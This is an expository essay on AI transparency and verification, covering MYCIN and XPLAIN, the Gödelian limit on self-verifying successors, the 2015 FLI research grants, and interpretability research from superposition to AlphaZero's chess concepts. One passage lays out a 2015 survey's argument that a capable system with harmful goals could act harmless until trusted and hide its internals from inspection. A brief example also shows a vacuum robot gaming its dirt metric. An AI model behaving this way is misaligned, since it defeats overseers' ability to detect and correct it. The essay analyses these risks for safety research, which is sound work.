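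In the same year, William Swartout described XPLAIN, his attempt to build the justifications in from the start. His test case was a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is dangerous in excess. Swartout gave XPLAIN medical facts, such as that high calcium, like digitalis, makes certain disturbances of the heart's rhythm more likely. He also gave it general principles of treatment, such as to check for anything that makes a drug more dangerous and reduce the dose if it is present. XPLAIN then wrote the program itself by breaking the overall goal into smaller steps, and recorded the facts and principles behind each one. If a doctor asked why the program asked for the patient's calcium level, XPLAIN could use this record to explain the danger to the heart, whereas MYCIN could only have quoted a rule about calcium.

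XPLAIN could give reasons only because people had supplied them, and it could not check whether they were true. Looking back ten years later in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) no longer thought that a rule's justification proved it correct. He regarded justifications as accounts, written after the fact, that help later readers interpret and improve a rule. He recalled labelling a printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", and thought a more accurate label would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know."

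A trained neural network is harder to inspect than either program because it has neither readable rules to quote nor a record of the reasons for each step.

### Checkers that share the fault

A system can often catch its own mistakes by redoing its work, but not if it repeats the same error. For example, the pneumonia score from the previous section subtracts a point for asthma. A program that adds up the score twice will catch an arithmetic error, but it won't detect the problem with the asthma rule because it uses the same rule both times.

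A checker is useful to the extent that its errors are independent of the system's. Suppose a system gets 10 answers out of 100 wrong, and the checker misses a tenth of all wrong answers. If their errors are unrelated, about one of the 10 wrong answers gets through. If both programs learned from the same misleading data, the checker might approve all 10. Having a second system check the answers is therefore better than having the first system check its own only if the second tends to make different mistakes.

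A check can also be flawless and still use the wrong standard. The Future of Life Institute's priorities article repeats a textbook example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. The robot repeatedly dumps its dirt on the floor and cleans it up again. A checker that measures the dirt collected would give it a high score. The requirement should have been a clean floor, but no proof could have revealed this, because a proof shows only that a system meets the written requirement. The article concludes that nobody can verify the specification itself, because there is no separate formal definition of "beneficial" to compare it with.

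### The Gödelian obstacle

Mathematical logic limits what a system can prove about its own reliability. A formal system is a set of axioms with rules for deriving statements from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent formal system of the usual kind can prove its own consistency if it is strong enough to express basic arithmetic.

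The priorities article raises the problem for AI systems that modify or improve themselves, possibly many times in succession. We can see the difficulty by imagining a system that takes an action only if it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action is safe:

1. The AI designs a successor that also acts only on proofs in T. Before switching it on, the AI needs to prove that the successor will act safely.
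2. It cannot work out every action in advance, particularly if the successor is more capable. It needs a general argument.
3. The obvious argument is that the successor takes only actions that T proves safe, and whatever T proves is true, so all of its actions will be safe.
4. To use this argument, the AI has to prove within T that whatever T proves is true. This would also prove that T is consistent, because a system that proves only truths can never prove a contradiction.
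5. By Gödel's theorem, T can prove this only if it is inconsistent. But in ordinary logic an inconsistent system can prove anything, including that every possible action is safe, so the proof would be worthless.

The AI could avoid this problem by giving the successor a weaker formal system, since a stronger system can sometimes prove a weaker one consistent. But then each generation would have to reason with a weaker system than the one before, even though the goal is self-improvement.

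The article's claim applies only to using formal methods "in the obvious way" on functionally similar systems. According to the article, it was unclear whether researchers could overcome the problem, or whether other verification methods of similar strength would have it too. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* (2015), a longer companion document, repeats the passage but also suggests that good software engineering standards may give more confidence in large AI systems than formal proof.

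Gödel's theorem rules out a proof within T that everything T proves is true, but many narrower checks and proofs don't require one. The AI can still check any single proof its successor produces, one step at a time. It may also be able to prove specific facts about the successor, such as that a fixed limit in its code prevents it from ever giving more than a certain dose of a drug.

The theorem also does not apply to statistical evidence, which does not provide certainty. Suppose testers run the successor on 300 cases chosen at random and find no unsafe action. If it acted unsafely in at least 1% of cases, the probability of this result would be at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The testers therefore have fairly good evidence that the true rate is below 1%, without having proved anything about the successor's reasoning.

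This kind of evidence also has weaknesses. The testers would need about 3 million cases without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that the rate is below one in a million. The priorities article describes a similar problem with the mathematical guarantees available for machine learning, which mostly cover unrealistically simple settings and even then require prohibitively large samples. The calculation also assumes that the test cases are typical of those in actual use and that the testers can recognize an unsafe action, but a tester with the same fault as the system could miss every failure.

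## The research on explanation proposed and funded in 2015

Two documents set out the research that the Future of Life Institute hoped to encourage in 2015. They treat transparency very differently, but people often confuse them because they share long passages and both group their computer-science questions under verification, validity, security and control.

### Two research agendas

The shorter document is the Future of Life Institute's priorities article, which Stuart Russell wrote with Daniel Dewey of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the physicist Max Tegmark. In the article, verification is about whether engineers built the system right, and validity is about whether they built the right system. Security is about keeping unauthorized people from manipulating the system, and control is about how people can fix a system they built wrong.

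Researchers could make progress on all four without being able to follow a system's reasoning. A typical verification theorem, for instance, has the form "if the environment satisfies these assumptions, the behaviour satisfies these requirements". The word "transparency" occurs only once in the article, in a question about public debate over autonomous weapons. Two other passages are more relevant. One recommends studying how learned representations of human concepts would carry over to radically new situations, which might involve looking inside the system. The other quotes a 2008–09 panel of AI researchers who wanted better methods for "understanding and verifying the range of behaviors of complex computational systems", but this also concerns behaviour rather than reasoning.

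The longer document, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, discusses inspection in several places, including its section on ethics. Engineers could write a system's ethical principles as explicit rules, or the system could learn them from human behaviour and writing. People can read explicit rules, but some safety researchers argue that any set of them is incomplete and will lead to perverse results outside the setting it was written for. Learned principles might cover more cases, but people may not be able to inspect them.

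The survey suggests two ways to validate a system's ethics before anyone builds a superintelligence: inspecting the content by hand and testing it in simulations. Simulations can't fully test a superintelligent system's ethics, because it would have more actions available than the systems used for testing and its ethics would have to generalize to them. Inspection is therefore most valuable for the systems that testing covers worst, but it may not work if those systems learned their ethics.

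The survey's strongest argument for transparency concerns deception:

1. Developers suspect that a very capable system has harmful goals, so they isolate it and allow it very little influence on the world.
2. They eventually want to use the system, and once they do, they will find it hard to limit its influence.
3. If the system can work this out, it has a reason to appear harmless until the developers trust it.
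4. Its good behaviour is then poor evidence. If a harmless system and a deceptive one would both behave well with probability close to 1, observing good behaviour barely changes the odds between them.
5. The developers therefore need enough insight into the system's thinking to notice when it first forms the idea of deceiving them.

The survey concludes that transparency may be even more important than containment. This goes further than premise 2 of the 2015 argument, which said only that understanding might matter more as AI's role grows. The survey's argument assumes a system that has harmful goals and can plan around its overseers. Tests and a track record, which might otherwise substitute for understanding, would not help with such a system. The survey acknowledges a weakness in the argument, since the system may have disguised its internals before anyone inspects them. Inspection would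 work best if it began before the system could do this.

The survey proposes studying how easily the beliefs and goals of different kinds of AI system could be "read from the outside", and how well transparency to human inspection scales with different architectures and methods. On the second topic, it cites a 2013 article by Luke Muehlhauser on safety-critical systems. This restates premise 1 as a research question, and the survey offers no prediction of the answer.

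According to the survey, developers might adopt safety software more readily if it came with better inspection tools than they usually have, since programs that run on many machines are awkward to debug. If so, developers have their own reasons to want some kinds of transparency, which counts slightly against premise 3, the claim that capabilities research may neglect understanding.

### Robots that describe their routes

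GiveWell's example of transparency research was a project by Manuela Veloso, for which the Future of Life Institute recommended $200,000. Her proposal, which the institute published as *Explanations for Complex AI Systems*, covers autopilots and medical assistants as well as robots. She wanted people to be able to question such systems about their actions and then correct them. She planned to produce explanations by analysing logs of what a system sensed and did, guided by its known architecture.

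Veloso's team worked with its CoBots, service robots that carried items and guided visitors around a building at Carnegie Mellon. Kumar reports in *AI Researcher Manuela Veloso* (2016) that the robots had travelled more than 1,000 km on their own and repeated their paths so consistently that they could wear down the carpet. A CoBot detects walls as flat planes and matches them to a map of the building. It treats anything else, including a person, as an obstacle.

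The robots were out of sight much of the time, and the team wanted to know what had happened on each trip. The robots computed with numbers, such as distances to walls, motor speeds and map coordinates. The team used the word "verbalization", by analogy with visualization, for turning these numbers into language.

Two papers from 2016 describe the method. *Verbalization*, by Stephanie Rosenthal and colleagues, presents an algorithm that divides a robot's path into segments and turns each segment into a sentence. The wording depends on a chosen point in the "verbalization space", which represents the different ways of describing the same trip. Veloso told Kumar that descriptions could vary in detail, locality and specificity. For example, a developer might want a long account that includes battery levels, while a visitor might only want to know how long it takes to get between two offices.

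Suppose a robot makes a delivery from the seventh floor to the fifth, and its log contains the following (the figures are invented):

| Segment | Log |
| --- | --- |
| Corridor, floor 7 | 30 m in 50 s at 0.6 m/s; battery at 81% at the start |
| Elevator, floor 7 to floor 5 | 40 s waiting, 25 s riding |
| Corridor, floor 5 | 15 m in 35 s, including a 10 s stop for an obstacle; battery at 79% at the end |

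For a visitor, the robot might say: "I came down from the seventh floor in the elevator. It took two and a half minutes."

For a developer, it might say: "I left with my battery at 81% and drove 30 metres along the seventh-floor corridor at 0.6 metres per second. I waited 40 seconds for the elevator, and the ride to the fifth floor took 25 seconds. I then drove 15 metres, with a 10-second stop for an obstacle, and arrived with my battery at 79%."

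If the developer asked only about the fifth floor, the robot could give just the last sentence. All of these accounts match the log. The visitor's version omits the obstacle, which is fine for a visitor but unhelpful to someone investigating late deliveries, so a faithful account can still be the wrong explanation for a particular person.

The other paper, *Dynamic Generation and Refinement of Robot Verbalization* by Vittorio Perera and colleagues, is about how people ask for these accounts. The researchers studied how users requested different descriptions in dialogue, and used the data to train a language model that maps a request to a point in the verbalization space. When a user asks for more detail, the robot gives a description from a more detailed point. The model only interprets requests, so if it maps one to the wrong point, the user gets too much or too little detail, but the content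 still comes from the log.

Both papers are mainly about getting robots to narrate their routes rather than give reasons for them. A robot that says "I took the elevator" has not explained why it chose that elevator over another. To do so, it would have to report the alternatives its route planner considered, for example that the other elevator would have added 20 seconds. People wrote the planner, so they could presumably make it log this information too. According to Kumar, the team hoped to reveal the rationale for the robots' decisions. As a next step, Veloso wanted people to be able to correct the robots in plain language, for instance by telling one to come a different way next time.

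### Detecting the unfamiliar

Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University was also recommended for $200,000 in funding, for "Robust and Transparent Artificial Intelligence Via Anomaly Detection and Explanation". The project was about "unknown unknowns", things in the world that a system has no model of. Despite the title, its published summary does not discuss explanation, and GiveWell cited the project as an example of work on robustness to context changes.

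An image classifier trained on a thousand kinds of object will normally assign any new object to one of the thousand. The team tested whether conformal prediction could prevent this. This method outputs a set of possible labels large enough to contain the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 95%. It can also output an empty set, which amounts to abstaining.

Kumar reports in *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich* (2016, later updated) that conformal prediction worked very well when every test object belonged to a category from the training data, but failed badly on new categories. As training data grew, a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) became better at its original task, but also very confident that new objects belonged to categories from the training data. The researchers found a similar effect in a deep network that they trained on photographs from ten categories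 and tested on images from the video game NetHack.

The team then worked on anomaly detectors, which give each object a score for how unusual it is. One detector, Isolation Forest, repeatedly splits the data at random until each point is on its own. Unusual points tend to need fewer splits, so the average number of splits can serve as the score. Isolation Forest performed best in the team's rebuilt benchmark tests. Several detectors reached their best performance with only about 500 to 2,000 examples and got worse with more. A 2016 paper from the project gave a theory of why they learned so quickly, but the team was still studying the decline.

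The project's most notable result, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2018, was a method for choosing the score at which a detector should raise an alarm. Choosing this score is difficult because nobody has labelled examples of every unfamiliar object, or "alien". The method uses labelled examples of familiar objects, an unlabelled sample from the real world, and an estimate of the fraction of aliens in that sample.

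The principle is simple. Let α be the fraction of aliens. For a given alarm threshold, let k be the share of familiar objects that score below it, m the share of the mixed sample that does, and a the share of aliens that does. The detector misses these last objects. Then

m = (1 − α)k + αa, so a = (m − (1 − α)k) / α

Suppose 10% of the objects a car encounters are aliens, and 80% of familiar objects and 72.1% of the mixed sample score below some threshold. The share of aliens scoring below it is then a = (0.721 − 0.9 × 0.8) / 0.1 = 0.01, so the detector catches 99% of aliens.

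It also raises an alarm for one familiar object in five, because the guarantee covers only missed aliens. The calculation is sensitive to small errors. If the true value of m were 72.6%, the detector would miss 6% of aliens instead of 1%, so the method needs a large and representative sample. It also needs an estimate of the fraction of aliens, although the guarantee still holds if that estimate is too high.

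A car that raises an alarm could slow down and pull over, though Dietterich pointed out that braking may be dangerous if the unfamiliar object is a blanket of snow. The alarm shows that the object is unlike the training data, but not what the classifier took it for or why. Anomaly detection is one of the alternatives to transparency that could weaken premise 2, because it helps people decide when to rely on a system without following its reasoning. It would not help with a familiar case that the system gets wrong, such as the pneumonia patients with asthma.

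The detection work continued for years. In *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, his presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Dietterich (2017) describes the goal as robustness when a system lacks knowledge about the world. In *(Some) Steps Toward Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Dietterich (2021) still lists detecting new categories "with guarantees" among his topics.

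In May 2016, he also gave the overview talk at a workshop on AI transparency, and he and his colleague Alan Fern presented "Toward Explainable Uncertainty". According to AgriTechTomorrow's *Research aims to make artificial intelligence explain itself* (2017), Fern then led a four-year project to translate the decisions of deep networks into sentences and visualizations, with money from DARPA, the US military's research agency.

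### Meta-reasoning as a way to understand people

The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* describes the winning projects without naming the researchers, but one is evidently Stuart Russell's. It is mainly about value alignment, which means making a machine's objectives match what people want. Its core technique extends inverse reinforcement learning, where a system infers people's goals from what they do.

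A simple version of this technique assumes that people always choose the best action for their goals. Suppose a chess player misses a forced win that is five moves deep. A system that assumes perfect play would conclude that she did not want to win. If it instead assumes that she can look only two moves ahead, her mistake is compatible with wanting very much to win. In the grant summary's example, humans have not yet cured cancer, but this does not show that they don't care about it.

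The previous section described meta-reasoning, the theory of how a reasoner should spend limited computing time. The theory can also predict what a sensible person with limited time will overlook. The project proposed using it both for this and for the machine's own choice between deliberating further and acting at once.

If Russell's project succeeded, machines would better understand human reasoning. The footnote on transparency and meta-reasoning was about making machines' reasoning understandable to people, so GiveWell mentioned the project under value learning rather than transparency. The two goals are related, because a system that has learned people's values correctly needs less supervision, but people would still want a way to check what it had learned.

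A few other projects on the list were closer to examining AI systems from the outside. One proposed adding a layer of AI agents to police other agents and report unusual activity. Another planned to build simple models of partial solutions to the Gödelian obstacle, which limits what a system can prove about a successor.

### Translating known states and deciphering unknown ones

To explain a system's behaviour from its internal states, someone has to record them, work out what they represent, and express this in a way that suits the listener. Veloso's team concentrated on the last task. The CoBots' states were easy to interpret because programmers had chosen which number would hold the robot's position, and the map showed which corridor that position was in.

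A trained network is just as easy to record, since engineers can print every activation. But the log might show only that unit 3,417 output 0.82, and nobody assigned a meaning to that unit. The verbalization algorithm would have nothing to translate until researchers discovered what the unit, or the pattern it belonged to, represented. A language model could still turn the numbers into fluent, plausible sentences, but they might not accurately describe what the network did.

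Veloso's project is therefore a poor test of premise 1. It shows that people can get understandable accounts from a system whose parts they designed, which MYCIN had already shown for a different kind of program in the 1970s. Premise 1 is most worrying for systems that learn their own internal representations, and the project provides very little evidence about those.

The choice is defensible, because robots with separate, hand-built modules existed and people had to work with them. Even after researchers have deciphered a network, they still have to decide how much detail to give, and the verbalization space is a sensible way to organize the options.

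The funder noted that deep learning was under-represented among the winners, though some projects did study it. One project in the Future of Life Institute's list studied networks that recognize objects. According to its summary, "very little is understood about those networks". The researchers wanted to make training more reliable and to estimate how confident a network should be in each prediction. They planned to estimate confidence by measuring how far a new image lies from the region where the network works well. Another project investigated whether deep learning could acquire moral concepts in the way humans do. Neither project proposed to work out how a network reasoned in a particular case.

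### The funder's later assessment

Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reviewed the programme after the projects had run for a year and a half. Dewey, who had helped administer the competition and had since joined the funder, thought that four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow and that nine others looked promising enough that the funder might have supported them directly. He had low confidence in these judgments because nobody at the funder had evaluated the projects in depth.

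Open Philanthropy avoided naming most projects to protect researchers' reputations, so the review contains no verdict on Veloso's work. About eight of the 37 projects had been below the cut-off before Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. It judged from their first-year reports that six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. The review also cites the institute's count of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organized or attended. Open Philanthropy used these figures as a rough guide to how many researchers had encountered ideas about AI safety, but they don't measure how much anyone learned about making AI systems understandable.

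The budgets were small. Many projects ran for three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, which the funder thought was less than the cost of one graduate student. It would be unfair to expect a project of that size to solve the problem of understanding neural networks.

The funder had also become more worried that researchers might describe work they would have done anyway as AI safety. The review doesn't accuse anyone in particular, and the evidence on the explanation projects is mixed. Veloso's robots had been navigating for years before the grant, but Kumar describes the work on verbalization as a new direction. Dietterich's web page lists the institute, DARPA, the US National Science Foundation and Huawei as supporters of his anomaly detection research, so at least some of it could probably have gone ahead without the grant.

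The programme may have had further influence through other funders. Russell advocated using wording similar to the institute's in a National Science Foundation call for proposals, and the review cites the agency's letter to researchers, "Self-Monitoring and Self-Assessing Intelligent Systems Research". The title refers to the self-checking kind of meta-reasoning. Open Philanthropy reported that the agency's program director had contacted Russell partly because of the institute's open letter, though it did not know whether the grant competition had played any role. The institute had meant its grants for work that government science agencies were unlikely to fund, but by the time of the review the National Science Foundation was inviting research on at least one part of the subject.

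## Why greater capability may make reasoning harder to understand

The projects of 2015 hardly tested premise 1, the claim that people may become unable to understand AI systems as the systems grow more capable. The stronger version of the premise, that understanding tends to shrink as capability grows, requires a reason for the two to be linked. Researchers have suggested several reasons, but there is a serious objection to each.

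### Size

More capable networks are usually larger, and a larger network has more parts to explain. But people already handle things too big for one person to understand by dividing up the work. Chris Olah, who in 2019 led a team at the AI company OpenAI that studied the insides of neural networks, thought the same could work for AI. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019) reports Olah's belief that researchers could turn a network into readable code. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, but it would be faithful to the network and people could understand it. Probably no programmer knows the whole kernel, but most parts of it have someone who can explain them.

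In the discussion under the post, Olah's colleague Gabriel Goh suggested that, to count as "faithful", the readable version should be able to replace the original network with no loss of accuracy. This standard is demanding because it rules out the simplified approximations that many explanation methods produce.

Daniel Filan, another commenter, reviewed the post about a year later. Olah's team had by then published work on the internals of an image network, but they had inspected weights and neurons by hand, and Filan did not expect this to scale. Simple arithmetic supports his view. If one unit takes an hour to explain, a network with 10,000 units would take one person about five working years, and a network with 10 million units would take about 5,000 years. Software could do most of this work, but people would need some way to check its explanations.

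### More features than neurons

That estimate assumes that each unit responds to only one thing. In practice, many units are "polysemantic", meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One possible cause is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units. Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022).

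Suppose a layer has only two units but has to record three features of a text: whether it mentions dogs, taxes or violins. For simplicity, let the units output negative numbers as well as positive ones. The network can give each feature its own direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the others:

dogs = (1, 0), taxes = (−0.5, 0.87), violins = (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer stores a text by adding the pairs for the features present. To read a feature back, the next layer multiplies the stored pair by the feature's pair, number by number, adds the two results, and replaces any negative total with zero.

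- If the text mentions only dogs, the layer stores (1, 0). The totals are 1 for dogs and −0.5 for each of the others, which become 1, 0 and 0. This is exactly right.
- If it mentions dogs and taxes, the layer stores (0.5, 0.87). The readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both features show up at half strength.
- If it mentions all three, the pairs add up to (0, 0) and every reading is zero.

This works well when features rarely occur together. If each of the three appears in 1% of texts, independently of the others, two or more coincide in about 3 texts out of 10,000, so the network can represent the third feature with very few errors. If each appears in half of all texts, the readings are wrong half the time. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, reports that the trained toy networks also represent more features when the features are rarer.

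With five features at 72-degree intervals, a text about one feature also produces a false reading of 0.31 for each of its two neighbours. The network can remove these by subtracting 0.31 from every reading before it replaces negatives with zero, but this also reduces the true feature's reading from 1 to 0.69. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a more recent review, describes this trade-off as general, since suppressing small interference shrinks the real values. Packing also helps more with storage than with computation. For some families of yes/no tasks, a network of fixed depth needs a wider layer to compute the answers than to store them.

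This makes the network hard to understand, because the output of a single unit no longer shows which feature is present. In the three-feature layer, the first unit outputs −0.5 for both a text about taxes and a text about violins. An engineer needs to know the features' directions to tell the two apart, and training doesn't produce a list of them. Finding the directions is harder in wide layers, because these have room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than units.

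Toy networks provide limited evidence about real ones. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear" what would carry over, and at the time they knew of no unambiguous demonstration of superposition in a real network. Polysemantic units do not prove superposition, because, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out, they also appear when features have perpendicular directions that do not line up with the units. If two features are stored as (0.7, 0.7) and (−0.7, 0.7), both units respond to both features even though there is no superposition.

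It is also unclear whether superposition gets worse as networks become more capable. It occurs when a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Larger networks have more dimensions, but they presumably learn more features too, and the toy models don't show which grows faster. Superposition also doesn't destroy the information, because the next layer has to be able to use it. Researchers can read the information too if they find the right directions, and they have had some success at this with language models.

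### Limits of computation

Some obstacles would remain even with a perfect record of every feature. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* states that predicting exactly what complex software will do is in general impossible with less computation than running it. The survey does not give the argument, but a simple version goes like this:

1. Suppose someone has a predictor P that works on every program and always finishes before the program itself would.
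2. Write a program D that runs P on D, waits for the prediction, and then does the opposite. If P predicts "yes", D outputs "no".
3. P finishes before D does, as promised, but its prediction is wrong.
4. So no such predictor exists.

The argument rules out a shortcut that works on every program, but many individual programs have shortcuts. A program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 performs about a million additions, while the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the answer, 500,000,500,000, in one line. Anyone with a network's weights can find its output on one input by running it, but people want to know why it gave that output, or what it would do on inputs they haven't tried. The survey proposes that safety research should aim to show that behaviour stays within certain bounds, even if nobody can predict it exactly.

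*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló et al., 2020) compares kinds of model by how much computation it takes to answer questions about single decisions. For example, what is the smallest set of facts that guarantees a decision, whatever the other facts are? Under the pneumonia score described earlier, patients with 5 or more points go to intensive care. For a patient over 65 with low blood pressure and asthma, the smallest set is just "asthma", because nobody with asthma can score more than 4.

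With a point score, a computer can check such a guarantee quickly by assuming the least favourable value for every other fact. This doesn't work with a neural network, because one input can reverse the effect of another. Trying every combination soon becomes impractical. Three yes/no facts have 8 combinations, but 300 have about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Barceló and colleagues proved that no method can be fast on every neural network, assuming that P ≠ NP, a conjecture nearly all computer scientists accept. By their measure, linear models and decision trees are easier to explain than neural networks. Their paper also contains a theoretical result suggesting that shallow networks are easier to explain than deep ones, which is the closest result in this literature to a proof of premise 1.

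Similar results hold for circuits, the small parts of a network that account for a particular behaviour. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham show that many versions of the search for circuits are intractable, and that several remain so even if we accept approximate answers. Some less ambitious versions are tractable.

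These worst-case results show that every fast method fails on some networks, but those networks may be nothing like the ones developers train. Finding the best weights is also intractable in the worst case, even for a tiny network, but developers can train enormous ones because they don't need the best weights. Researchers are also still working on circuits, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) is about finding them automatically with provable guarantees.

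The formal questions are also only loosely related to understanding. A computer might find that the smallest set of facts that guarantees a decision is a list of 400 pixels, which a person could not interpret. Even a short list would leave out how the network gets from those facts to its output.

### Concepts that people do not have

A capable system might also reason with concepts that people have never needed. Chess is a good place to look for such concepts, because players have written down their ideas for centuries and machines have long played better than any human.

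AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues nevertheless found many strong correspondences between its internal representations and human chess concepts (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022).

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for the rest. They first compared the network's activations on its own games with its activations on grandmasters' games. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions and the human games in 7,857, which hints at some patterns that human play lacks. They then searched for individual concepts:

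1. AlphaZero looks ahead by simulating lines of play. For a given position, the researchers compared the line it preferred with worse lines it had considered. They looked for a direction v for which v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations in the better and worse lines. In other words, the better line always scores at least as high in that direction. They favoured directions that involve few units.
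2. They tested whether each concept was teachable. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
3. They tested for novelty by checking whether they could reconstruct the direction more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human games. This removed another 27.1% of those that were left.

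Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would remain. Many of the original candidates represented familiar ideas or applied to a single position, so those removed were not necessarily too difficult for people.

The researchers then worked with four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

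| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12. That looks too small to reflect variation between concepts, because the breakdown implies a standard error of at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. The gain would still be more than twice the standard error.

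The study had no control group of grandmasters who did the puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. The gain may therefore have come from easier later puzzles, or from players just learning to look for strange moves. The researchers call the study a proof of concept.

One of the puzzles illustrates the new ideas. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. This takes an extra move, but the pawn push weakens Black's king position. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, which is 9 points for 6 by the usual count, and come out better. Without the pawn on h6, the same sacrifice loses. Every element is familiar to a strong player, but the combination goes against principles that players learn early. The grandmaster's score on this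 concept rose from 0 out of 4 to 2 out of 4.

These results can support either side of the argument about premise 1. Some of the best players alive initially failed to solve three-quarters of the puzzles, and the researchers admit that what the puzzles for a single concept have in common is not immediately clear. A player who finds the right move after studying examples has learned something, but may be no better able to state or check AlphaZero's reasons.

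On the other hand, people in the chess study did learn from the internals of a system much stronger than they are, after studying just a few examples of each idea. Filan had proposed Go as a test of whether this was possible. In his review, he wrote that Go players had learned a lot from strong programs' moves and estimates of winning chances, but that he knew of no new Go knowledge that came from the programs' internals. The chess study provides an example of such knowledge in chess.

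This example is favourable, though, because the researchers picked concepts that another network could learn and taught them to some of the world's best chess players. They did not measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is teachable, and doctors or officials who rely on an AI system will rarely be as expert in their fields as those players are in chess.

### Olah's curve

Understanding need not decline steadily as capability grows. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* describes a curve that Olah had drawn of how interpretable models are at different strengths:

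- Very simple models are easy to understand. In a linear model, for example, anyone can read the weights.
- Somewhat stronger models are confusing. Olah's theory is that they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they make do with muddled ones that only roughly fit.
- As models approach human performance, they can afford the proper concepts and become clearer again.
- Beyond human performance, their concepts stay crisp but become more and more alien.

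If this is right, premise 1 is false over a range of capabilities and then becomes true at about the point where it matters most. Hubinger was more hopeful about the last stage, because he thought the final decline might only reflect the limits of an unaided human, and that an overseer with AI assistance might keep up.

When asked where he would put AlphaGo Zero, a Go program closely related to AlphaZero, Olah said he could only speculate, but hoped people could still understand its abstractions with effort. He expected the downward slope to consist of ideas that are extremely useful once internalized but take more and more work to grasp. The grandmasters' experience fits this description well, though one system is not enough to establish that there is a slope.

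Olah's evidence for the rising part came from image recognition, where he found that InceptionV1, a 2014 network, had clearer concepts than the weaker AlexNet from 2012. Filan was unconvinced, pointing out that researchers did not know how the networks constructed these apparent concepts, and that a wide enough search for the image that most excites a neuron produces bizarre pictures. He also argued that clear concepts can be hard to recover. Human concepts are easy for humans to understand, but neuroscientists cannot simply read them off the wiring of a brain.

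The best later test in image recognition is *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel. They showed people images that activated a given unit strongly or weakly, and asked which of two new images would activate it more. Across nine networks, people did no better with larger models or with models trained on more data. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1. This counts against Olah's prediction that clarity would keep improving. But the test covered only single units, so it would miss clear concepts that stronger networks might store in directions spanning several units.

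Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues claim to have found evidence for the final decline in a 2025 conference paper, *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They studied a network with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level without looking ahead. They trained simple classifiers to detect six human concepts, such as control of the centre, from the activations in four of its 18 layers. The best classifiers were right about 80–85% of the time in the early layers, but accuracy had typically fallen to 50–65% by layer 15. They conclude that the network becomes less human-like as it becomes more capable.

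Their experiment doesn't show this, because it compares layers within one network rather than weaker networks with stronger ones. The result could also arise because the last layers have to choose a move, and by then the network may have discarded facts about the position that it no longer needs. A proper test of the curve would apply the same measure to many networks of different strengths and examine features as well as units.

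### Whether accuracy requires opacity

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, rejects the assumption made so far that capable systems will be opaque networks that somebody has to decipher. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is often a myth, and that developers should build models that people can read from the start.

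Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether defendants in the United States will reoffend. Its formula is secret, and it can draw on more than a hundred pieces of information. Rudin compares it with a short list of rules that an algorithm found in data from Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years if the person is:

- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
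- anyone with more than three prior offences.

They predict no arrest for everybody else. They are about as accurate as COMPAS, and a defendant can check the result in seconds. Rudin also expects simple models to match complex ones more generally, because many datasets have a large number of different models that are almost equally accurate, and if that set is large enough, it probably includes a simple one.

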